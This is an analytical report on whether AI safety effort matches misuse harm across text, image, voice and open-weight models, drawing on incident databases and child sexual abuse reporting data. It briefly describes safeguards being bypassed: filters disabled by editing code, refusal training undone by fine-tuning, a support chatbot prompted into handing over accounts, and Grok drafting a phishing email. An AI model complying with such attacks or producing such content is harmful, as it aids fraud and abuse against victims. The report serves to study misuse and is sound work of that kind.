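# Does AI Safety Effort Match Misuse Harm Across Text, Image, Voice and Open-Weight Models?

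## What is compared: kinds of output, ways of release, harm and effort

Most people use generative AI to produce text, images, video and sound for ordinary purposes, but some use it against others, by writing scam messages, making fake nudes of someone they know, copying a voice or fabricating a video. Developers, websites and governments work to prevent this, but their efforts are uneven. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) found in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* that safety tests are concentrated on text. Judging whether effort matches harm requires deciding which kinds of output to compare, what counts as harm and as effort, and what a gap between the two would prove.

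### Output and release

A modality is the kind of output a model produces: text, image, video or audio (including voice). The input does not affect the modality, so generating a picture from a sentence counts as image, and generating a moving clip from a photo counts as video. Many current products handle several modalities, so the term applies to each output rather than to the product.

How a developer releases a model is a separate matter. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let people send requests. That makes a hosted service, whose provider can filter, log and block use. Or the developer can publish the weights, which makes an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. (People often call such models "open source", though most developers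 who publish weights keep back the training data and the training code.)

It is tempting to list open-weight models beside chatbots and image generators as one more kind of AI. But open weights exist for text, for images and for voice, and each has hosted counterparts. The two distinctions cross, and the result is a grid of six cells, here with a few well-known examples:

| Output | Hosted service | Open-weight model |
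|---|---|---|
| Text | ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Image and video | Midjourney, Veo (Google) | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI), Wan 2.x (Alibaba) |
| Voice | ElevenLabs | XTTS (Coqui) |

The two columns simplify the ways a model can be released. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to models whose weights, code and data anyone may use without restriction. For safeguards, the most important distinction is between using a model through an interface and downloading it. A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the Chinese developer Z.AI and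 the governance group Concordia AI.

People can also reach the same model through a chat page, a social media account, an app or a programming interface. Each of these is a surface, and protections can differ between them. DeepSeek's models belong in both the hosted and open-weight columns, since people can chat with them on the company's own service or download the weights. "Nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude, are harder to place. They look like hosted services to their users, but many run on open-weight models, and the original developer can't see or stop what happens on them. Those apps belong in the open-weight column.

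### What counts as misuse harm

Misuse harm is harm that someone causes to other people by deliberately using an AI system against them.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 191 cases from media reports, uses a wider definition. It includes any deliberate use to "facilitate, augment or execute actions that may cause downstream harm", and also attacks on AI systems themselves, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own restrictions. The narrower definition counts a jailbreak only once somebody uses the result against a person. This leaves out little actual misuse, because nearly all the attacks on AI systems in the paper's collection were research demonstrations.

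Both definitions leave out accidents. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from the published literature, codes each risk by who or what causes it and whether it is caused on purpose. It consistently codes risks from malicious actors as human and intentional, and generally codes false or misleading information as caused unintentionally by an AI system. The same false sentence can result from a malfunction or from misuse. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a job applicant has malfunctioned, but it is misuse if a rival asks the chatbot to invent the record and mails it to the employer.

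The comparison also excludes harm that a chatbot does to its own user, and this exclusion matters more. Bengio and colleagues describe people who developed strong emotional dependence or delusions in long exchanges with chatbots, and some who took their own lives, though investigations into those cases were still under way. These are not misuse harms, because nobody aimed the system at a victim. But they arise in conversation, so leaving them out probably makes text look less harmful than it is. An assessment of all safety spending, not just spending on misuse, would need to include them.

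Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. In February 2024, two activist groups used AI to recreate the voices of people killed in school shootings to press Congress on gun laws. The use was deliberate, and the dead could not consent, but the groups were not acting against them. Marchal and colleagues count such cases as a new, lower-level form of misuse, but the definition above excludes them.

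### Three cases in the grid

In October 2026 NewsRadio710 reported, in *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax*, that a mother had lost $5,400 to scammers who used AI to clone her daughter's voice. The case belongs in the voice row, but the column for way of release is harder to assign, because a person who hears only a voice on the phone cannot tell whether the caller made it with a commercial service or with a program on a laptop. Much voice fraud will have this problem, so a tally by way of release will include fewer cases than a tally by modality.

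A student downloads an image model and uses it to make a nude image of a classmate. This case is a composite, but each step is well documented. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of abuse to tools that appeared in 2022. One, DreamBooth, could teach an image model a particular person's appearance from three to five photos, so a school yearbook or social media page could provide enough. Someone with modest technical skill can do this at home, where no provider sees the request. The case belongs under both image and open-weight models. The picture is a deepfake, a synthetic image, video or recording that appears to show a real person. It is also non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), a sexual or nude image made or shared without the consent of the person in it. If the classmate is a minor, it may also be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which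 is illegal to make or possess in most countries.

Phishing, or sending messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords, belongs under text. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, carried a Reuters investigation in which reporters had chatbots draft phishing emails and plan a simulated campaign. Grok, xAI's chatbot, wrote a phishing email but added a warning against real-world use. The reporters and a Harvard researcher, Fred Heiding, then tested some of the emails on about 100 elderly volunteers. The investigation belongs in the cell for hosted text as evidence about a safeguard, but it does not count as harm because the recipients had volunteered. If a criminal sent the same email to strangers, it would do real harm, and nothing in the email would show that a chatbot wrote it.

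Some cases involve more than one modality. Marchal and Xu (2024), in *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*, describe an employee who transferred about $26 million after a video meeting in which every other participant was a computer-generated imposter. The fraud used both fake faces and fake voices. Counting the case once under each modality inflates the total, while dividing it between them requires a rule for the split. Because the sum is so large, this choice can considerably change a modality's share of harm.

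### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder, rarer or easier to trace. Six layers matter here, roughly in the order in which a developer builds a model, people use it and its output spreads:

1. Training-data filtering: the developer removes harmful material, such as pornography, before training, so that the model never learns to produce it.
2. Refusal training: the developer trains the model further, with examples and human ratings, to decline harmful requests.
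3. Input and output filters: separate programs check each request on its way to the model and each result on its way to the user.
4. Account monitoring: the provider records who asks for what, looks for patterns of abuse and suspends offenders.
5. Provenance marks: the provider puts a hidden signal or a record of origin into the output, so that others can recognize it as AI-made.
6. Moderation by hubs and platforms: model hubs, which are websites that distribute downloadable models and add-ons (Hugging Face and Civitai are the best known), take down models built for abuse, and social networks take down the abusive output.

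Two image models from 2022 show how much safeguards can differ. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own computers, filtered sexual material out of the training data, screened prompts and results, required registration and suspended suspicious users. People still got some explicit pictures out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a license and a filter for explicit content. Users could disable the filter by editing the code, and versions of the model became leading tools for making AI-generated NCII. The comparison suggests that open release made misuse easier, but it is not a clean test, because Stability AI had also trained its model on weakly filtered web data that contained pornography.

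Of the safety layers, training-data filtering lasts best once someone downloads the weights, because users can't restore what the model never learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than methods applied after training did. That figure comes from text about biology and may not carry over to images and nudity. With enough further training, a user can still teach a filtered image model to produce nudes.

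Refusal training is also released with the weights, but Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. One skilled person can do this and upload the altered model for unskilled people to download. Filters and account monitoring no longer apply, because the user runs the model without them. Most provenance marks are also lost. Developers can try to build a mark into the weights, but users can remove it by altering the model.

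The remaining safeguard is moderation by model hubs and social networks. Hubs can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues observe stops many casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere. Social networks can remove a fake nude whichever kind of model produced it. Neither does much about a ransom call, because it reaches the victim by phone.

Hosting a model makes the full stack of safeguards possible but does not guarantee it. Kamachee and colleagues report that in late December 2025, users of Grok's hosted image editor made non-consensual sexual images on a large scale.

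### Three claims and a ratio

The complaint that developers protect the wrong things combines three claims: that effort doesn't match harm, that visibility causes the mismatch, and that the mismatch is a misallocation. A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The mismatch claim is a matter of counting. It needs a measure of harm and a measure of effort for the same modalities over the same period. Safety effort means the work that goes into safeguards and into testing them. Companies seldom publish it, so researchers have to use proxies such as the number of published safety tests. A modality's harm share is its fraction of all counted harm, and its effort share is its fraction of all counted effort. Then:

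effort-to-harm ratio = effort share ÷ harm share

Suppose, with invented numbers, that images receive 20% of the effort and account for 50% of the harm. The ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.4. A value below 1 means less effort than the counted harm would suggest. Everything else then receives 80% of the effort for the other 50% of the harm, a ratio of 1.6. If one modality is below 1, at least one other must be above 1, because the effort shares and the harm shares each add up to 100%. Because the ratio compares shares, it doesn't measure total effort. If every developer doubled its effort across the board, the ratios would stay the same, and all of them could equal 1 while the effort was far too small everywhere.

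The ratio depends on accurate counts, but a large enough gap can withstand large errors. In the invented case, suppose the counters had missed half of the harm outside images. The true harm share of images would be 33%, and the ratio would be 0.6, still well below 1. The ratio would reach 1 only if the harm outside images were four times what they counted. Much smaller errors could explain a ratio of 0.9.

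The unit of harm matters at least as much. The California mother lost $5,400 and the classmate lost no money, but each counts as one victim. There is no agreed way to convert between dollars and victims, so a mismatch between effort and harm that appears in only one unit is weak evidence.

The claim that visibility drives safety effort is causal, so a low ratio alone cannot support it. Visibility can mean product visibility, which is how many people see a product in use, or harm visibility, which is how easily an outsider can see that a given harm involved AI. A woman shown in a fake nude knows that she never posed for it, but the reader of a phishing email cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Better evidence would come from cases where visibility changed but harm did not, such as the same tool before and after a scandal. One would also have to rule out other explanations, such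 as the possibility that text is easier to test or brings in more of the money that pays for testing.

Many counts of harm are based on news reports, and Marchal and Xu warn that the press may favor sensational incidents. If developers also respond to news coverage, effort and counted harm will rise together, and the ratio will stay close to 1 while unreported harm goes unaddressed.

Misallocation is a judgment about where effort should go, and it depends on what additional effort would achieve rather than on the average effect of existing effort. Making that judgment requires knowing how much harm an additional unit of effort would prevent in each cell, how severe that harm is, and how many blocked users would move to a less protected tool (displacement). A low ratio of effort to harm for open-weight voice models would not be a mistake if users could remove every available safeguard in an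 afternoon. A high ratio for text may also be justified. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That effort is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened, so a count of past harm includes nothing to compare it with.

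## Counting misuse incidents by modality

The simplest way to measure misuse harm is to collect known cases and sort them by what the AI produced. The main public sources are the AI Incident Database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies the database's entries, and the OECD's incident monitor. All three depend heavily on news coverage. In the AI Incident Database, fake images, video and voices greatly outnumber AI-written text as tools of misuse, but this difference may reflect what people notice more than how often each kind of misuse occurs.

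### How the trackers collect cases

Anyone can submit an article or public document to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. A near harm could be a voice-cloning scam in which a bank employee steps in before the victim sends the money. Editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The event has to be specific, so an article about a general trend doesn't qualify.

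Editors attach every report of the same event to a single entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives over 750 incidents supported by more than 3,000 reports, so counting reports instead of incidents would have produced a total about four times too high. By the end of July 2026, incident numbers had reached 1618.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the database's reports and adds no cases of its own. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method. One request to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet summarizes an incident, lists its harms and categorizes the type of risk and its cause. A second request rates the severity of each harm from that structured list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led the model to misclassify some cases. In spot checks, about 20% of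 incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The tool also records the main purpose of the AI system involved, such as generating deepfake video, which makes a count by modality possible.

The OECD's monitor selects cases automatically, without human editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated news. Another model merges events that look alike. In September 2026 the monitor held about 17,629 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the number in the AI Incident Database.

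Much of that difference comes from what the monitor counts as one incident. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and later ones are likely to become a separate event. A trial months after a scam could therefore count as a second incident, while the database's editors would attach it to the first. The monitor also counts general articles as incidents. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* is a single incident that covers a whole year of deepfakes, and OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) is another that covers $893 million of American losses and £1.28 billion of British fraud. Atherton and McGregor would exclude such aggregate stories from the incident count. The first entry's task label, "content generation", also doesn't separate text from video.

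The monitor is better suited to tracking press coverage than to counting incidents by modality, for which the AI Incident Database is a better starting point. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, uses the monitor to trace how coverage shifts among 14 themes, including synthetic media and cyberattacks.

### Turning entries into a count

A count of misuse has to exclude unintentional harms such as robotaxi crashes, wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match, and court filings with invented citations. The MIT tool records whether someone caused each incident on purpose, and the MIT AI Risk Repository puts the intentional share at about half. A narrower label, for malicious actors, applied to 35% of all incidents in an earlier set of figures and to 57% of incidents from 2025. Most of these (329 of 426) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

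Neither label matches misuse harm exactly, so someone has to read the borderline cases. For example, attackers might prompt a company's support chatbot to give them control of another person's account. This case belongs in a count of misuse because the attackers have used an AI system against the account's owner, although Atherton and McGregor treat it as a security problem.

The database's editors have separate tags for systems that generate images, video and audio, and they use "voice cloning" only when a source establishes that AI imitated a particular voice. If the modality is mixed or unclear, they use the umbrella term "synthetic media". The MIT tool gives each incident one primary purpose, so a fake video of a minister speaking in a cloned voice is presumably counted under video but not under voice. A researcher can avoid this by counting the case under both modalities, but the shares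 can then total more than 100%.

The editors have merged most duplicates, but some overlap remains. They may give a scam campaign one entry and a well-documented victim of that campaign another, because both are useful to people searching the database. Anyone counting cases should drop one of the two.

Finally, the count needs an "unknown" class. Booth (2026) reported in TIME, in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the reports name Meta but not the tool the scammers used. The editors avoid the tag "Unknown" and instead use a general class or omit the specific name, so a researcher has to add the unknown class during the count.

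In most cases, it will be unknown whether the model was hosted or open-weight, and dividing these cases in the same proportions as the known ones would be a mistake. Victims and reporters recognize the name "ChatGPT", but they have no name to report when an image model runs on somebody's laptop. Open-weight models are therefore probably more common among the unknown cases, so incident counts are weak evidence of whether hosted or open-weight models do more harm.

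### What the counts show

The most detailed tally of recent entries comes from Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site that grouped the database's 2025 entries by type. TechRound and Voice&Data reported the results. An earlier tally appeared in The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). For 2026, Atherton's quarterly *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) sorts new entries by theme. The table lists these alongside the MIT figure and the results of Marchal and colleagues, who did not use the database.

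| Count | Period | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | January 2023 to March 2024 | 258 links between a misuse tactic and a modality | Image 33%, text 30%, audio 20%, video 17% |
| The National | 2014 to mid-2025 | About 1,100 incidents of all kinds | Deepfakes 17% |
| Cybernews, in TechRound | 2025 | 346 incidents of all kinds | Deepfakes 52% (179) |
| Cybernews, in TechRound | 2025 | 132 frauds involving AI | Deepfakes 81% (107) |
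| MIT AI Risk Repository | Most recent years | Incidents of all kinds | Image, voice and video generators about half |
| Atherton | Added February to July 2026 | 257 incidents of all kinds | Four themes made up mostly of synthetic media 53% (137) |

Deepfakes make up 17% of the database in one row and 52% in another. The two figures are compatible because they cover different periods, and in a field that changes this fast, a share means little without its dates. The 17% figure goes back to 2014, when almost nobody could make a deepfake. The National also found that deepfakes had made up almost a third of each year's incidents since the start of 2023.

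The MIT and Cybernews figures agree well, even though MIT used a language model to sort the entries and Cybernews used its researchers, so the sorting is probably sound. But both sorted the same entries, so their agreement isn't independent evidence about misuse in the world. The largest single purpose category in the MIT tool is deepfake video. Cybernews put fake audio, video and images into one class, so its count can't be used to rank the three.

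The Cybernews total of 346 is plausible. The database gained 101 entries from August to October 2025 and 108 in the next three months, or about 35 a month. But editors keep adding older cases after a year ends, and at least 37 of the entries they added from May to July 2026 describe events from 2025. If Cybernews counted by the date of the event, those 37 would bring its total to 383. The deepfake share would still be about half, between 47% if none of the additions were deepfakes and 56% if all were.

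The figure of about half is a share of all incidents, including those involving robotaxis and faulty court filings, rather than of misuse alone. Cybernews counted fraud separately, and deepfakes made up 81% of those incidents. The themes in the 2026 roundups give a similar result. Excluding the themes that consist mainly of accidents and institutional failures removes about 100 of the 257 entries, and the four synthetic-media themes make up roughly nine in ten of the rest. That somewhat overstates synthetic media's lead, since the four themes also include some data leaks and some influence campaigns written with ChatGPT.

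The titles of individual entries show the same pattern. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists 27 scams, and at least 22 of the titles mention a fake image, video or voice, including three that mention only a voice. The roundup also includes Google's allegation that a group used its Gemini model to build phishing sites, but Atherton filed it under cybersecurity.

Text appears often in the database, but seldom as misuse. Most of the 2025 entries name no tool, and ChatGPT is the one named most often, in 35 entries. These cases range, according to TechRound, from a copyright dispute in a German court to reports about users' mental health, and neither kind is misuse harm.

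### An earlier study with more text

Text featured much more prominently in the study by Marchal and colleagues, which looked only for misuse. They searched millions of sources, including social media, blogs and news sites, with a commercial-style monitoring tool that was not open to the public, and added a manual keyword search. They then removed duplicates. Two of them independently identified the tactics used in each of the 191 cases, such as impersonation or faking evidence, and settled disagreements by discussion.

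Linking each tactic to the modalities involved produced 86 links to images, 78 to text, 51 to audio and 43 to video. One case can add several links, so these counts are not shares of cases. For example, a fake social media profile with a generated face and biography adds one link to images and one to text, and a case with two tactics can add more.

The most common modality varied by type of misuse. Audio and video made up 49 of the 56 links for impersonation. Sexual imagery of adults was split evenly between images and video, while nearly all child sexual abuse material consisted of images. Text accounted for 24 of the 44 links for scaling and amplification, which means using AI to automate work or spread content in bulk.

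That last tactic explains much of the difference from the database. It includes content farms, which fill websites and online shops with cheap generated articles and books to earn money. Readers may be worse off, but the farms don't target anyone in particular, and the database's editors would want a specific event that caused a specific harm. Taking out scaling, copyright infringement and counterfeiting reduces text from 30% to 22% of the links. This removes too much, because some of the scaling served scams and political campaigns. Even so, the definition of misuse alone can change text's share by several points.

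Their keywords may have favored synthetic media. The list included "deepfake", which newspapers use for all kinds of fake video, images and voices. English has no equivalent word for a fraudulent email written by a chatbot, and a reporter who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote it won't use "GPT" or "Claude" either.

### Why the entries are a skewed sample

An event enters the database only if somebody notices the harm, suspects AI and tells a journalist, the journalist finds it worth a story, and a volunteer or editor then adds the story. Atherton told Booth that all the reporting worldwide is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. Atherton also said that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer press attention, so even a trend within one modality can be misleading.

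Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English. The gaps can be large. In spring 2026, Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, then accounted for about 15 of the 148 entries in the May to July roundup. The same search in other countries might well have found as many.

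One editor's research also affected the shares by modality, because nearly all the Kosovo entries were fake images and videos. The four synthetic-media themes make up 51% of the batch with those entries and 46% without them. A thorough search of police records for AI-written fraud could lower the share by even more than the Kosovo entries raised it.

Incident counts also don't reflect the size of each incident. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 has one entry about a playschool owner in Indore, India, who lost about $1,080 to a caller with a cloned voice, and another about deepfake advertisements that defrauded 5,000 Swedish investors of 500 million kronor. Each counts once, as does the mass production of sexual images with Grok around the same time. If deepfake advertisements usually reach thousands of people and cloned voices usually reach one, a count of entries will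 greatly overstate the importance of voice relative to video.

Severity ratings from the MIT tool don't fully correct for this, because the tool rates financial loss, physical harm, privacy and other harms on separate scales, and Mylius does not treat a given level on one scale as equal to the same level on another. The ratings can distinguish a large fraud from a small one, but they can't be used to weigh frauds against fake nudes.

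### What happens when text goes unnoticed

For comparing modalities, the most important of these biases is that AI misuse is easier to notice in some than in others. People seldom recognize AI-written text, even when they realize it is part of a fraud.

Take an invented year in which a tracker records 180 misuse cases involving images, video or voice and 60 involving text. Synthetic media appears to account for 75% and text for 25%. Now suppose that 30% of the synthetic-media cases come to light as AI misuse, but only 5% of the text cases do. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives the true number:

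- synthetic media: 180 ÷ 0.30 = 600 cases
- text: 60 ÷ 0.05 = 1,200 cases

After adjusting for detection, text accounts for two-thirds of the misuse, even though synthetic media leads the count by three to one. The order reverses whenever the gap in detection is wider than the gap in the counts, and here people are six times as likely to notice synthetic media. If they had noticed 10% of the text cases, the same counts would imply 600 cases of each.

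The same arithmetic applies to real counts. In the Cybernews tally, deepfake frauds outnumber other AI frauds by 107 to 25, or 4.3 to one. If people were more than 4.3 times as likely to recognize AI in a deepfake fraud as in any other, the other AI frauds would actually be more common. Nobody has measured that ratio, but 4.3 doesn't seem implausible when a deepfake fraud features a famous face and another AI fraud may be an ordinary-looking message. In Marchal and colleagues' data, images lead text by so little that a detection rate 10% higher for images would explain the whole difference.

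People also sometimes attribute incidents to AI when none was used. Someone who hears a relative's voice on a bad line, for example, may blame AI for a call from a human impostor, so the word "purportedly" in many of the database's titles is justified. If a fifth of the 180 synthetic-media cases had involved no AI, the true number would be 480 instead of 600. This mistake seems less likely with text, because few people suspect AI there.

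Reports of text misuse often come from the company that runs the model. Google made the allegation about the phishing sites, and Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude Code assistant in a large cyberattack. Nobody can make such disclosures about a downloaded model, so the recorded text cases probably overrepresent hosted services.

Incident counts give a rough minimum for misuse. The database includes about 180 deepfake cases from 2025 alone, though a few may turn out not to involve AI. The counts can also show which modalities people use most for a given tactic, such as audio and video for impersonation. They rank modalities by how much press attention their misuse attracts, so they are a reasonable measure of how visible the harm is. But they can't establish that synthetic media does more harm than text, or that hosted models do more than open-weight ones,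 and they can't rank modalities by victims or money lost. Victim surveys and complaints to authorities such as the FBI are better suited to those questions, since people can report losses or abuse that journalists never hear about.

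## Measuring sexual image abuse from reports and surveys

Sexual images are probably the most carefully counted form of AI misuse. Companies report the material they detect on their services, watchdogs search the web for it, and researchers survey people about whether anyone has made such images of them. Yet the results for children range from a few hundred identified victims to more than a million, mostly because the sources cover different cases and count different units.

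Suppose a boy uses a nudify app to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo and posts it in a group chat. If the girl finds out, she can mention it in a survey. A company will report the picture only if it scans that chat and recognizes the picture as abuse. A watchdog will count it only if it reaches a public website or the girl reports it herself. If the boy never shares the picture, it will probably not appear in surveys, company reports or watchdog counts.

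### What companies report

American companies must report any CSAM they become aware of to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit, has run it since 1998. The public can also send reports, but companies filed over 99% of the 21.3 million received in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies filed any, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of the total. One large company can therefore shift the national total by changing how it scans its services.

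NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-linked reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. The 2025 figure breaks down like this:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users making or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to make it by uploading a file and typing a prompt | 30,000+ |
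| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, without a prompt | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000+ |

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a total of more than 1.5 million reports. Subtracting Amazon's reports leaves about 400,000, but the six smaller categories add up to only about 330,000. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even if NCMEC rounded each smaller category down to the nearest thousand, that would hide at most 6,000 reports. Roughly 65,000 reports are therefore in no published category.

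Only the 7,000 reports in the third row, about 0.5% of the headline figure, definitely involve an AI-made image. NCMEC also gives a broader count of more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material, which matches the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows. Most of these are the 145,000 reports of people engaging with or altering a file. Some of those people may have produced a new abuse image from an old one. Others may have uploaded a known image to an AI service whose scanner caught it before the model produced anything. If the 145,000 reports and the 133,000 unclear ones all involved an AI-made image, the total would be 285,000, about forty times the 7,000.

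The CyberTipline also receives no report when someone runs an open-weight model on a laptop until the output reaches a service that scans for it. The 30,000 attempts in the table are therefore evidence only about hosted services, and they don't show whether most attempts happen there.

### Amazon's million reports

For half a year, many people misread these figures. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first six months of the year, under a headline about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, and OpenAI was second with 75,000. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that the newspaper ran a correction the next day, but the correction said only that the figure included attempts to create material as well as AI-made material.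 A press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

A Bloomberg investigation provided the explanation in January 2026, and The Star republished it in full as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon had been scanning the data it collected to train its models. Its software computed a hash of each file, a short digital fingerprint, and compared it with the hashes of known photographs and videos of real victims. Amazon removed and reported every file that matched. The company said none of the reports concerned AI-made material.

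Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and several AI companies about such reports, wrote to the center the same day. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the reporting form had a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI", which the instructions reserved for files that the company believed to be AI-generated. In practice, companies also ticked it for old photographs in training data, text prompts that asked for CSAM, and attempts to upload known material. Companies could clarify in a free-text box, but Amazon submitted hundreds of thousands of reports, presumably through an automated system, with almost no detail. Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the AI-linked reports in that half-year involved no AI-made image.

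Even that overstated what Amazon had found. The company had set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, and its staff later reviewed the matches and found nearly all were wrong. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that, in the final count, 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports concerned confirmed CSAM and it had retracted the other 1,093,671. So more than a million of the 1.5 million AI-linked reports for 2025 concerned neither AI-made images nor abuse.

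Without the retracted reports, about 400,000 remain. Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-made CSAM, partly because an NCMEC official had told Bloomberg that, Amazon aside, AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's breakdown, published two months later, makes that conclusion look too strong. Amazon's AI division had also filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of those were among that year's 67,000, AI-linked reports from other companies and the public rose about elevenfold, from about 36,000 in 2024 to about 400,000 in 2025. About 105,000 of the 400,000 came in the first half of 2025, leaving nearly 300,000 for the second.

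The cause of that rise is much less certain. More people may have misused AI tools, but companies may also have scanned more uploads or ticked the box more often. Grassley opened an inquiry in April 2026 into how eight companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, were reporting, and NCMEC has since told the Senate Judiciary Committee that all eight have improved their reporting. Better reports will help the police but make it hard to compare the figures for 2026 with those for earlier years.

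### The labels on the files

Counting files instead of reports avoids some of this confusion, because an analyst looks at the file itself. NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made between January 2023 and December 2025. Companies marked just over 11,000 in the same period, about one-fourteenth as many, although the form has had an option for it since October 2023.

The companies' checkbox is therefore unreliable, since it produced hundreds of thousands of false signals in Amazon's case and missed most of the AI-made files that other companies sent in. NCMEC's labels are better evidence, but analysts see only what companies send and can label only what they recognize. The labels also cover just 158,000 files over three years, a small number compared with the 61.8 million files that arrived in 2025 alone.

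File counts are also a poor guide to the number of people harmed. By the end of 2025, NCMEC knew of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made CSAM, many of them abused by someone in their lives. That is about one identified victim for every 570 labeled files. An offender can make hundreds of pictures of one child, while other pictures show children who haven't been identified or don't exist.

### What a watchdog finds

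The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British nonprofit that finds CSAM on the web and gets it taken down. Its analysts follow up reports from the public and search on their own. Euronews (2026) reports that they label an image as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI, or if the creator left information about how AI was used. The main count includes only images realistic enough to pass for photographs, because British law treats those like photographs. The IWF lists cartoons and other plainly artificial pictures separately.

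In 2025 the IWF counted 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos. The breakdown in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* shows how much a trend can depend on the unit:

- Reports containing such material rose from 193 in 2024 to 491, or by 154%.
- Videos rose from 13 to 3,443.
- Images and videos together rose by only about 15%, because the IWF's two-year total of 15,036 implies about 7,000 in 2024.
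- Still images must therefore have fallen by about a third, from nearly 7,000 to 4,586.

Depending on the measure, the increase in 2025 was either very large or modest. The fall in still images may be real, because the IWF's analysts think some offenders moved from images to video as new open-source video models came out. It may also reflect what the searches happened to find. The average report led to 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a few large collections could account for much of the difference between the years. The IWF cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public sends them.

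*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%, 2026 Half-Year Figures Top Entire* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. (The IWF's own page gives 4,586 for 2025, which would make the increase 38%.) The monthly rate was 2.8 times that of 2025, but 2025 was a low year for still images, and the rate was about 1.8 times that of 2024. The growth is substantial on either basis, but the comparison with 2025 alone overstates it.

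The video figures are the most useful part of the IWF's data for comparing modalities. Video rose from almost nothing to 43% of the AI-made items in one year, so an estimate of video's share of the harm based on 2024 data would have been out of date within months. The Brussels Times reports 1,286 videos for the first half of 2025, which leaves about 2,150 for the second. The IWF placed 65% of the AI-made videos it assessed in 2024 and 2025 in the most severe legal category, compared with 33% of AI-made images. Counting one video as equal to one image therefore understates video's share of the harm.

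AI-made pictures were still only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. That share is probably too low, and the error may be growing. Analysts used to recognize AI images by their polished, airbrushed look, but in 2025 they found that this no longer worked because many were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. They count an image as a photograph unless visible mistakes, a note from its creator or a victim reveals that it was made with AI.

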